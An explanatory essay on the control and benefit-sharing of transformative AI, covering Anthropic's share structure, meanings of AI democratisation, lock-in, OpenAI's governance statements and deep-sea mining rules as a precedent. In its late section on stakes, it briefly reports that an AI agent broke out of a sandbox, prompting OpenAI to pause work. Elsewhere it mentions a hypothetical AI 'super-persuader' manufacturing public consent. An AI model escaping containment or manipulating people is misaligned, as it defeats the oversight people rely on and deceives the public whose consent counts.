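# Who Should Control Transformative AI and Who Should Share Its Benefits

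## The two questions and the grounds for a claim

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and society on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. It raises two political questions, who should control it and who should share its benefits. Control means the right and the practical ability to decide whether to build an AI system, what it does, who may use it and when to stop it. Benefit allocation means dividing the income, ownership and access that AI produces.

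An answer to one question does not answer the other. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every adult an equal dividend, a citizen might live comfortably on the money and still have no vote on whether the next system goes ahead. If voters can block a new system by referendum but shareholders keep all the profit, that citizen receives nothing. A politician could describe either arrangement as sharing AI with the public.

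Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do, though companies define it differently. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. A system could be transformative without being superintelligent, for instance by automating most office work at an ordinary human standard.

### Who holds the decision rights in late 2026

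Private companies, mostly American, own the strongest systems, so company law settles much of the question of control by default. A board of directors, normally elected by shareholders, hires and dismisses the chief executive and has formal authority over what the company builds. At several of these companies, founders have arranged the share classes so that their own votes outweigh everyone else's. Larry Page and Sergey Brin had majority control of Google when it listed in 2004, according to IMD's *Does SpaceX herald a new era of corporate dictatorship*, and Mark Zuckerberg still holds an absolute majority of the votes at Meta. Elon Musk has special shares with ten votes each in SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Nobody can dismiss him as chief executive of SpaceX without his consent, according to Open MIC's *Investor Brief*, which cites Reuters.

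Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the clearest example of how voting power can be separated from financial stakes, because it had to publish its arrangements before selling shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The offering was the largest initial public offering in history, and the company's market value briefly exceeded $2 trillion on the first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

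The terms became public in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US securities regulator in October. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explained that a single share carries 50.1 percent of the general vote and no claim on profits. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds that share. Holders of ordinary stock split the other 49.9 percent. Amazon and Google hold another class of stock, which has a full claim on profits but no votes except where the law requires them. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of that equity, and could give away nearly all of it and still have a say over the controlling vote.

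*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, gives the size of the voteless stakes based on the final prospectus. Amazon held 14.6 percent of the stock and Google 13.4 percent, before a small dilution. Zinner also says the founders' power is limited because the general vote elects only three of the seven directors, while a separate body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects the other four. How firm this limit is remains debatable, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

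Suppliers of chips and cloud computing have another kind of leverage. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. Zinner puts the company's total contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Because Anthropic has committed so much money to machines that others largely own, it has good reason to stay on good terms with the owners. Zinner's account gives no sign that any supplier has used this leverage.

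Governments have authority over all of these parties. A legislature can ban a type of system or require a licence for it, an agency can refuse an export permit, and a court can order a company to stop. None of these powers brings the public any money. They also belong to particular states, so a person in Kenya or Peru affected by an American model has no vote in the company or in the country that regulates it. If the few people who do hold these rights became able to impose decisions on everyone else without effective checks, political writers would call this power concentration.

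### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

AI companies have often promised to "democratise" the technology, a word that blurs the distinction between controlling AI and benefiting from it. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) looked at how companies used the word and found four distinct meanings.

Democratising use means making AI easy for many people to use. This often benefits people, for instance when someone far from a clinic can get medical advice. But wider use is not always better. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from it, and anybody who had it could use it to design toxins.

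Democratising development means helping more people build and alter AI systems. For example, more than a thousand volunteers around the world spent about a year building BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. A company can also release a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, so that anyone can run and modify a copy. This gives people control over their copies, and the company cannot take that control back. Even a restricted release may spread further than intended. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but they leaked a week later.

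Democratising profits means spreading the income of the organisations that build and control advanced AI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said it would be a failure if most of the value went to a handful of companies on the American West Coast. Taxes, philanthropy and binding pledges by companies could all spread this income without necessarily changing who controls the technology.

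That leaves the democratisation of governance, which means giving more people influence over decisions about how to use, develop and share AI and what to do with the profits. Seger and colleagues want this to make decisions legitimate, meaning that people accept them as fairly made and well considered even if they would have chosen differently.

These aims can conflict. If the public, properly consulted, wants to restrict access to a dangerous model, democratic governance requires making AI use and development less democratic. Seger and colleagues argue that governance should then take priority. In their view, spreading access or money has no value in itself. It is good when it fits the interests and values of the people it affects, and democratic governance is the way to find out whether it does. Societies already restrict nuclear weapons and some medicines on this basis. They conclude that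 "AI democratisation" is a mostly unfortunate term, and that people who only mean "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility".

The argument for justifying governance before distribution is persuasive, but it does not guarantee that the benefits will be widely shared. A national electorate could decide, through an impeccable process, to keep all the gains from AI at home. Seger and colleagues note that existing democratic institutions cover only decisions that stay within the borders of democratic societies. Governance should come first only if the right people take part, and a further appeal to governance cannot settle who those people are.

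Democratic input is also very different from democratic control, because the holder of power may ignore the public's advice but is bound by its decisions. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2024) describes Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which both tried to involve the public in company decisions, as initial steps. It proposes a scale of "Democracy Levels" to mark how far an organisation has gone.

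### Grounds for a say or a share

People give several reasons why those outside these companies should have a claim on transformative AI. Some reasons support a say in controlling it, some support a share of its benefits, and a few are weaker than their popularity suggests.

The broadest ground for a claim is that people should have a hand in decisions that affect them. Seger and colleagues base their case for democratic governance on this principle, but it applies too widely. A shop's closure affects its customers, yet nobody thinks they may vote on it. Transformative AI would affect everyone alive and a great many people not yet born, so the principle would give all of them a voice in nearly everything. It provides no guide to how much weight to give each person, whether a translator who loses a livelihood or a patient who gains a treatment. It is also circular, because whom a decision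 affects depends on which way it goes. The principle is a good reason not to leave people out entirely, but it is little help in designing a voting system.

Bearing the risk of a decision is a narrower ground for a claim and, for the most dangerous systems, a stronger one. Seger and colleagues compare AI developers under competitive pressure with BP, whose cost-cutting they largely blame for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. BP saved money, but much of the damage fell on others. Lichtenberg quotes a reference to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from Anthropic's own filing. Investors who read it can decline to buy, but the rest of humanity cannot opt out of those risks.

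But societies routinely manage risk to third parties without giving them a vote. Pedestrians rely on speed limits, insurance and the right to sue rather than approving each car journey. These protections work for ordinary harms but work badly for catastrophic ones, because compensation needs a surviving claimant and a defendant with enough money to pay. The risk argument therefore supports strict safety rules, or a public power to refuse the most dangerous steps. It gives much less support to public involvement in the daily running of an AI company, and no particular support to a dividend.

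A third claim is that the people who produced the training data are part-owners of the resulting models. Models learn from text, images and code made by enormous numbers of people, most of whom neither expected this use nor were paid for it. The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, a bill before the US Congress, rests on this claim. One objection is that learning from common knowledge does not usually create a debt. A surgeon who trained on textbooks owes the price of the books, not a percentage of a lifetime's fees. Any one person's contribution to a model is also tiny, and the developer could have done without it. Defenders answer that the contributions are indispensable taken together. This is true, and it suggests a collective payment instead of millions of individual royalties. But it is hard to see why the collective should be one nation, since the contributors live all over the world.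 People who contributed nothing to the data would also have no claim.

Investors and workers have the most familiar claim. They put in money and years of effort when the outcome was uncertain, and fewer people would do so again if governments confiscated the return. This justifies a return, but not necessarily authority over outsiders. Someone who pays for a bridge, for example, may be entitled to collect the tolls without being entitled to govern the town on the other side.

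Anthropic's share sale is some evidence against the usual defence of joining control and benefits, which is that investors will not hand over money without control. Buyers paid tens of billions of dollars for shares after the company had told them, in a passage that Lichtenberg quotes, that holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. But those buyers were trusting founders who own the same stock, and they might have felt differently about trusting a legislature. The argument from investment also does not settle how large the return should be. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had raised $141 billion before the offering, less than a tenth of its peak value on the first day of trading. The argument does not show how much of the difference is a reward for risk and how much is the luck of being early in a very large market.

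Need is a simpler ground. If AI does much of the work that people now do for wages, many of them will need another source of income, and Google DeepMind's comparison of economic policies considers how ownership of capital could come to matter more than wages. Seger and colleagues list easing the burden of lost jobs and keeping the gap between countries from growing among the aims of sharing profits. But need gives a claim against anyone who has plenty, so it points towards general taxation and offers no special reason to take the money from AI companies. It also leaves open who should control AI. People who depend wholly on payments from others, and have no say over whether the payments continue, are in a weak position even if the payments are generous at first.

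The last ground is that nobody knows for certain which moral views are right, so it would be reckless to let any one of them direct the future. Tyler John, in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, proposes aligning AGI to a process that responds to every person's full set of values. Unlike majority rule, under which 51 percent can get everything, this process would keep some place in the future for a minority's unusual concerns. He also describes the proposal as moral hedging. If a few kinds of outcome are vastly more valuable than the rest, a world that gives many views a share will probably contain some of them, while a world that follows one view might contain none.

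This argument is unusual among the six because it supports spreading influence even to people who are not especially affected, needy or deserving. It has two problems. First, specifying a process that responds fully to everyone's values requires hard choices, which are easy to miss because such a process sounds good almost by definition. These include how to count a person who says that one issue matters a million times more than any other, and whether to reserve part of the future for people who value cruelty. Second, anyone confident in a particular moral view will see compromise as a loss, and may prefer a small chance of getting everything. John replies that if many people reason this way, they will race to build AGI loyal to their own values and destroy much of what they wanted in the process. This reply is most persuasive when rivals are similarly strong, and less so for someone who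 is already winning.

### Lock-in

All of these claims assume that somebody can still grant them. Lock-in is a distribution of power or wealth that the people who lose from it can no longer change.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) uses a broader definition, which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman developed. A feature of society becomes locked in at a certain moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that moment and much less uncertain afterwards. By this definition, a feature can be locked in even when rulers remain able to change it but never wish to.

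The essay takes the idea seriously because AGI could weaken the forces that have made past regimes temporary. Rulers die, their successors want different things, subjects rebel, and institutions drift away from their founders' intentions. Forethought asks the reader to imagine a dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand the text and have the goal of enforcing it. It would then design its police and military machines to obey the constitution and accept the AGI's ruling in any dispute. Copies of the AGI, stored in many places, would protect it from destruction. Later versions would learn and change, so the regime would periodically reload the original and have it check that their goals had not changed. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way, if each could verify what the other's machines were built to do.

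The standard objection is that historical upheaval has always undone such designs. Forethought replies that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. The comparison shows that past upheaval does not guarantee future upheaval, but it does not show that history is becoming more stable. The scheme also needs an AGI whose goals its makers can reliably set and check, and present methods for doing so are imperfect. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that transformative AI could produce societies stable for billions of years, called his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

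A more modest version of lock-in is possible without such technology. The founders' controlling share at Anthropic keeps its 50.1 percent however much new stock the company issues, and the share that lets the trust choose most of the board has no expiry date, as Lichtenberg notes. At SpaceX, Musk cannot be removed without his own vote. Shareholders who dislike these terms can sell their shares but cannot remove the terms by voting. These arrangements are not lock-in in the full sense, because a legislature can still override a company's charter. The worry is that transformative AI might give some company or government so much power that no stronger party would remain to overrule it.

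This is why the timing of a decision matters. While holders of power still need other people's work, taxes, votes or cooperation, those people can bargain over both control and benefits. After lock-in, they can still make requests, but they have no leverage. But an early rule can also be locked in, and a constitution enforced by machines would preserve mistakes as well as good ideas. OpenAI's 2023 appeal to deliberate while the stakes are low was one response to this problem.

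## OpenAI's 2023 appeal to deliberate while the stakes are low

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), published in February, three months after the release of ChatGPT, set out the company's approach to AGI, which it defined as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI intended to release increasingly powerful systems along the way instead of building one in private and releasing it all at once. It argued that a gradual transition would give people, policymakers and institutions time to see what the systems do, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. It asked people to use that time to work out together what they want "while the stakes are relatively low".

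OpenAI hoped for a global conversation about how to govern these systems, distribute their benefits fairly and share access to them fairly. Governance concerns control and distribution concerns benefits, while access involves some of both. Someone who can use a powerful model may gain income and influence from it, but cannot stop the company from changing or withdrawing it.

OpenAI also asked for independent audits, public consultation on major decisions, and public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, but it did not propose any body through which the public could overrule a company. It hoped the world's institutions would eventually agree on very wide bounds for the use of AI and leave individuals free within them. In *Governance of superintelligence*, a post from May 2023, OpenAI wrote that people around the world should set these bounds democratically, and admitted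 it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

The appeal depends on the claim that deliberation should start early. OpenAI defended this claim mainly by pointing out that people need time to adapt, but other writers have given stronger reasons for it.

### Sharing before anyone knows who will win

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) asked what people with very different politics should all want if superintelligence were on its way. One of their answers is that people should insure one another, by promising to share the gains if they win in return for a share if they lose. This would leave them better off because nobody is sure who will create advanced AI, or where or when, and most people get less out of each extra dollar as they grow richer (diminishing marginal utility).

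Bostrom and colleagues borrow the term "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Unlike Rawls's imaginary veil, the uncertainty about AI is real, so even selfish parties have a reason to make the bargain.

Suppose five companies are racing for a prize of 100, and each has a 20 percent chance of winning. Each company's utility is the square root of its wealth, so winning the whole prize gives it a utility of 10. Without an agreement, each company has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the five agree to split the prize equally, each is certain to get 20, which has a utility of about 4.5. The agreement more than doubles each company's expected utility, even though the prize is no bigger.

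After the race, the winner refuses to share because sharing would leave it with 4.5 instead of 10. The losers would still sign an agreement to share, but they have nothing left to offer. The companies therefore have to agree before the race, and the agreement has to bind the winner afterwards.

A company may also refuse before the race is over. If it puts its chance of winning at *p*, it expects 10*p* from going alone, so equal sharing looks worse to it once *p* is above about 45 percent. It might still accept a bigger guaranteed share if that share is at least 100*p*², because the square root of 100*p*² is 10*p*.

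| Company's estimate of its own chance | Expected utility of going alone | Smallest guaranteed share it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 4 |
| 45% | 4.5 | about 20 |
| 70% | 7 | 49 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

A bargain is possible until the winner is certain, but the other companies get steadily less from it as the winner becomes clearer. Overconfidence is a more serious obstacle, and people who found AI companies are probably prone to it. If all five companies put their own chance of winning at 50 percent, each will demand at least 25 percent of the total. Those demands add up to 125 percent, so no deal is possible, even though all five would gain from a deal based on the true odds.

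The example also assumes that the companies start with nothing. If each already has 100, it would want a guaranteed payment of about 17 to give up its gamble, instead of 4. The gamble is worth 20 on average, so a rich company would gain little from insurance. Ordinary people with few savings would gain much more, but they have no chance of winning and so nothing to promise in return. The argument therefore gives the leading companies a reason to insure only each other.

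Bostrom and colleagues imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would die with everyone else in an AI catastrophe. They need a separate argument, based on risk, to include her among those who share the benefits. In their view, fairness requires that she get a share if things go well, because only then could anyone compensate her for bearing the risk.

They apply similar reasoning to control, suggesting that most people would rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 percent chance of none. This supports guaranteeing individual rights, however the money is distributed. The argument is less likely to persuade the unusual people who would take the gamble, some of whom may be running the AI race.

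If equal sharing fails, a small guaranteed minimum may still be achievable. If the winner gives away 5 of the 100, its utility falls from 10 to about 9.7, while that of each of the four losers rises from 0 to about 1.1. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 percent of output would pay everyone alive $40,000 a year. At that level of wealth, whether the rich give anything at all matters much more than whether they are very or slightly generous.

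### Interests that harden

A second reason to start early is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, a British scholar who published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his best-known line: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, change has become expensive and slow.

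*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, describes how this happens. People and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and groups form with an interest in keeping it. These groups then obstruct attempts to control it. In AI, they now include shareholders, chip suppliers, data centre owners, and businesses that have rebuilt their work around a model.

OpenAI's own promises have come under this kind of pressure. In the 2023 post, it cited a cap on shareholders' returns as protection against the temptation to "capture value without bound". By the end of 2024, in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, it said that investors needed "conventional equity" to provide as much capital as it wanted. OpenAI later removed the cap. This is only one company's promise, but it shows that making a rule early is not enough if the people who made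 it can also remove it.

Collingridge's dilemma also only partly supports acting early, because early decisions are made with little knowledge of their effects. He advised making decisions that people can correct later. Genus and Stirling (2018) list his suggestions in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, including keeping several technical options open and managing how entrenched a technology becomes. Collingridge thought a system of many small units was easier to change than one of a few very large units that depend on specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI has followed the second pattern, and Anthropic alone has listed $417 billion of future leases.

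### Institutions that need practice

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the world's institutions would need to become more capable and experienced before they could make complex decisions about AGI. Bostrom and colleagues had similarly recommended that policymakers work on existing global problems, partly as practice for larger ones. They noted that well-considered international norms and institutions typically take years or decades to create.

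*Alignment is not enough*, an essay published on Substack, uses a thought experiment to show why this work cannot wait. A company called Onus announces an AGI that reliably does what the company intends. The essay argues that a more legitimate body should take control, and suggests a council of powerful states that would have to agree unanimously on each use of the system. Each member could hold part of a secret key, so that none could run the AGI alone. Persuading states to join such a council would take a long time, but Onus's lead might be only a few months. Governments, criminals and rival companies would immediately try to seize, steal or copy the system.

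Onus could ask the AGI to design the council, but the essay argues that people would distrust a plan that came from the company or its machine, and that Onus might need to threaten force to keep a government from seizing the system in the meantime. It also argues that the company's leaders would be unlikely to wait. They might start by asking for cures for the deadliest diseases, find that existing health systems were too slow to use them, and set about changing those systems and then the governments.

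The temptation is plausible, though the essay supports it with a story rather than evidence. It is also uncertain how much institutions can learn from practising on easier cases. An agency that audits today's chatbots will learn to hire engineers and interpret test results, but not necessarily how to stop a company worth trillions of dollars or make a decision in a week that normally takes a year.

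### Consent before the act

The remaining argument would hold even if early deliberation did not improve decisions. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *AGI and Democracy*, complain that public debate has covered only guardrails for AGI, not whether to build it. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alex Pascal worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. They argue that the people are sovereign in a democracy, so a few people at a few companies have no right to make this choice for everyone without first getting a "democratic greenlight" from the public.

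The order matters because once AGI exists, voters can regulate it or try to share its profits, but they can no longer decide whether to live in a world with it. In an earlier version of the essay, *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), Lazar and Pascal warned that people might "sleepwalk" into a future they do not want.

They do not think companies can solve this by consulting the public. A company that accepts input still chooses the agenda and decides where input is welcome. They expect tens of billions of dollars of investment to shape that agenda, whatever the company's legal structure. They want deep democratic oversight and a publicly funded AI developer that works purely in the public interest.

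Bostrom and colleagues add a reason why later consent may be worth less. They imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. If one existed, majority support for a company's plans would prove very little, because the company might have used the AI to create that support.

Lazar and Pascal point to human cloning as evidence that societies can decline a technology. The comparison is helpful but limited, because cloning a person offered little profit and no military advantage. A country that gave it up lost almost nothing to countries that did not. Lazar and Pascal also leave open whose consent counts. An American referendum, for example, could not give consent for anyone in Brazil.

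### Objections to starting early

Critics can fairly say that a public that knows little about AI will deliberate badly. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) described most of the world as still thinking of AI as chatbots and better search. How much this matters depends on the question. People need expertise to decide which tests would show that a model can help design a pathogen, but not to decide whether the winner of a race owes something to the losers. In the example of the five companies, equal sharing beats going alone by the same ratio whether the prize is 100 or a million, so the companies need to know only that the prize may be large and that somebody else may get it.

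Another objection is that early rules may be designed for a technology that never arrives. OpenAI conceded in 2023 that most expert predictions in the field had been wrong. In 2019 the company hesitated to release the weights of GPT-2, a language model that seems weak today. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called this "a misplaced worry". If a legislature had turned that worry into law, it might have banned harmless models for years.

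Collingridge would recommend rules that people can revise. But if rules are easy to revise, the winner can easily revise them in its own favour. A sensible compromise is to make technical thresholds easy to change but voting rights and shares of the gains hard to change. Even this does not fully separate the two kinds of rule, because a fair share of access depends on what there is to access. The rules for deep-sea mining, which states wrote before the industry existed, offer a historical test.

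Low stakes also draw little attention. If a government had invited the public to discuss the ownership of superintelligence in 2023, companies and committed campaigners would have taken part, but most other people would have stayed away. They could later have said, with some justification, that they had never agreed to anything. An organiser can overcome apathy by selecting a panel of citizens at random and paying them to attend, though many such panels have had no power to bind anyone. Apathy seems to be the appeal's real weakness, because low stakes make people uninterested as well as impartial. The best time to deliberate may be after the public has noticed the issue but before anyone has clearly won.

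A more hostile objection is that early discussion could lend legitimacy to a project that people might otherwise reject. Genus and Stirling describe critics who say that official public engagement exercises leave the key commitments to be made elsewhere. They say participants discuss how to follow the path that powerful institutions have already chosen, and hardly discuss whether to choose another. OpenAI's appeal fits this description, because the company wrote that stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable, and its three questions for the world all assume that AGI will arrive. If the public spends years discussing how to share the gains, it could easily appear to have approved of the project.

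Staying out of the discussion would not help, because development would continue anyway. Putting refusal on the agenda and having someone other than the developer run the discussion would help. Without those two changes, the objection is correct.

Some critics think talk of AGI is itself a source of corporate power. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) links to the 2023 post and accuses Altman of warning about an existential risk while racing to create it. He argues that such warnings turn the people building AI into humanity's indispensable guardians and distract from existing harms, such as algorithmic surveillance of warehouse workers.

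In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) looked for this effect in two essays from late 2024, one by Altman and one by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Although the companies compete and the essays differ greatly in style, Barkett found the same rhetorical moves in both. Each man says he is not a prophet but goes on to prophesy, and presents AGI as the next stage of history. Each also admits to risks, but within a generally hopeful story that makes his own company seem essential. Barkett acknowledges that a close reading of two essays cannot show whether readers believed them.

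These critics are probably right that companies gain authority by describing the future. But a claim can be useful to a company and also true, and preparing for AGI does not have to come at the expense of warehouse workers. If companies have too much influence over how people imagine the future, the remedy is for more outsiders to join the argument. Barkett reaches a similar position, asking what institutions would let people outside the companies contest their authority.

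### OpenAI's later statements

OpenAI has returned repeatedly to its 2023 themes, but it has changed its account of who should decide. *AI progress and recommendations* describes two views of the future. If AI develops like earlier technologies, ordinary policy should be enough, and most uses of systems at the level of late 2025 should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens". If superintelligence arrives at unprecedented speed, OpenAI expected to work closely with the executive branches of several governments. It also thought the whole field might need to decide whether to slow down. Executives can act quickly, which is one thing Bostrom and colleagues wanted, but cooperation between officials and a company is very different from people collectively working out what they want.

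OpenAI's 2026 statements sound more democratic. In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman wrote that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, not by AI labs alone. He did not name a process that could overrule OpenAI. He acknowledged that the company had become "a much larger force in the world" and warned that it might sometimes trade some of its users' freedom for society's resilience.

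In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development when necessary. NDTV noted that the post, which also appeared as "Built to benefit everyone: our plan", contained no detailed roadmap.

OpenAI's promises about benefits have changed too. In 2023 it limited how much its shareholders could earn. In 2026 it promised everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" and suggested that governments might need to consider new economic models. Cheap access could be worth a great deal to people, but it is a product that OpenAI sells, and OpenAI now leaves the harder work of redistributing income to governments.

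Altman has also begun to worry that fear of AI could concentrate power. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports an August interview in which Altman said that people should "deeply control the future". He warned that those most frightened by the risks might be willing to give up a lot of liberty for safety. Wheatley took this as a dig at Amodei, who favours stronger government regulation. The concern is reasonable, but it also suits a company that would prefer less regulation.

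On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

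Constantin pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since agreed thresholds could work if someone enforced them, but the proposal does not yet limit anyone.

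### Whether the stakes are still low

The stakes in late 2026 are not low. Anthropic's market value has exceeded $2 trillion, so a rule about who gets the profits would now take money from people who are counting on it. The technical risks are also less hypothetical. In September, OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain it. Constantin quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A developer can still stop, but stopping has become harder, much as Collingridge would have predicted.

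OpenAI's 2023 claim that the stakes are "relatively" low is hard to refute, because until somebody builds superintelligence, the stakes will always be lower than they will be afterwards. A company could repeat the appeal every year without acting on it. A better test is whether the conditions for a bargain still hold, and to some extent they do. No company can be certain of winning, so the front-runners have something to gain from insuring one another. They all still need investors, chips and government permission, which gives the public some leverage over them. But most countries can already see that they will not build the leading system, so for them the veil of ignorance has largely lifted.

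Competition makes even the leading labs reluctant to hold back before their rivals do. The Chinese technology site Huxiu, in *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), relayed a report by The Information about an October staff meeting at OpenAI. Altman discussed three ways to govern superintelligence: an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a merger of the leading labs, and a single company so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. He preferred the regulator and rejected the dominant company, but he told staff that OpenAI could not afford to fall behind while it waited for others to agree.

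He hoped to settle on a direction within a year, by around October 2027. OpenAI internally expects that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. If both dates held, governments would have about five months to build a kind of institution that usually takes years or decades.

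## Deep-sea mining rules written before the industry existed

Polymetallic nodules are metal-rich rocks on flat parts of the deep ocean floor, many of them beyond the waters of any country. States agreed in 1970 that everyone should benefit from mining them. By late 2026 nobody had mined them commercially, so the rules are an unusually long test of whether countries can agree on how to share large profits before anyone has earned them.

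### The bargain of 1970 and 1982

The UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970) proclaimed the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its resources "the common heritage of mankind". No state or person could appropriate any part of the area. A future treaty would set up an international system to govern mining there and ensure that states shared the benefits equitably, with particular regard for developing countries.

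The UN General Assembly adopted the declaration by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. Agreement was easier because the text did not say exactly where the international area began, how to calculate an equitable share or who would pay for the new system.

Negotiators took until 1982 to turn the principle into a treaty, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Part XI, which covers the deep seabed, prohibited unilateral appropriation and created the International Seabed Authority to allocate and regulate mining rights, as Pecoraro and Shah explain in a brief for the United Nations University.

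A country without ships, engineers or capital can make little use of a legal right to mine, so Part XI did much more than provide for royalties. It planned an international company, the Enterprise, to mine on behalf of all the members. A company applying for a site had to propose an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority would reserve half of it for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Mining companies had to make their technology available to the Enterprise and to developing countries. Member states had to help finance the Enterprise's first mine, and limits on production would protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

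President Reagan announced in 1982 that the United States would not sign the treaty. Compulsory technology transfer was one of the main American objections, and other industrial states disliked Part XI too. The United States could reject the treaty without giving up the metals because Congress had passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980. The act lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to mine in international waters.

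### What the industrial states got in 1994

By the early 1990s the convention was close to taking effect without most of the countries that could afford to mine. Four years of talks produced the United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), which prevails over Part XI wherever the two conflict. Its preamble mentions "political and economic changes, including market-oriented approaches". The agreement removed or weakened most of the terms the industrial states had opposed.

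| Subject | Terms of 1982 | Terms of 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must make it available to the Enterprise and developing countries | Both must seek it on commercial terms, on the open market or through joint ventures |
| The Enterprise | Member states must fund one mine site | No state has to pay, and the Enterprise must start with joint ventures |
| Production | Limits on output | No limits, and development on "sound commercial principles" |
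| Payments by miners | Detailed rates | General principles, with rates to follow |
| Review of the system | A compulsory conference | A review if the Authority's members choose to hold one |

The agreement also gave the mining and metal-buying countries more control. The Authority's Council has 36 members, some of whom are grouped into voting chambers. One chamber has four large consumers or importers of the metals, another has four states that have invested heavily in seabed mining, and a third has four major exporters. The developing countries on the Council form a fourth. Most important decisions need a two-thirds majority, and a majority of any chamber can block them, so three investor states can stop a measure that the other 33 members support.

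The rules favour approving mining applications. Once the Authority's technical commission recommends an application, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its chambers. If the Council does nothing within a set period, normally 60 days, the application succeeds.

United Nations members adopted the agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Britain and Germany, which had refused to sign the convention in 1982, later joined it and now sponsor exploration contracts. The United States signed the agreement but never ratified it, as *A pragmatic approach to sovereignty on Mars* (2015) notes. Because the United States had the largest economy in 1994, the agreement still guarantees it a Council seat if it joins and wants one.

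### A share without a formula

The 1982 text set specific charges, including an annual fee of $1 million and, in one option, a production charge that rose from 5 to 12 percent of the metals' value. The 1994 agreement replaced these figures with principles. Payments must be fair to both sides, simple to administer and within the range that miners of the same metals pay on land. The Authority should consider a royalty, or a royalty combined with a share of profits. Miners must also pay a fixed annual fee once commercial production starts.

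The Authority has not adopted rates based on these principles. Once it does, it may revise them, but a revision will apply to existing contracts only if the contractor agrees. Early miners could therefore keep paying a rate long after others had realised it was too low.

The income will first cover the Authority's running costs. Part of the surplus will go into a fund for developing countries whose mining industries suffer from the new competition. Members have never agreed how to divide the rest. A 15-person Finance Committee must recommend the rules for dividing it, and the committee decides matters of substance by consensus. The Authority's 172 members ended their 2026 Assembly without agreeing on a mining code, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Staaten einigen sich nicht auf Regeln* (2026).

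"Equitable" could mean very different things. If mining left $500 million a year to distribute, an equal split would give each member about $2.9 million. A split by population would give India close to $100 million and Nauru, which has about 12,000 people, less than $1,000. A formula that favoured poor countries would give different results again.

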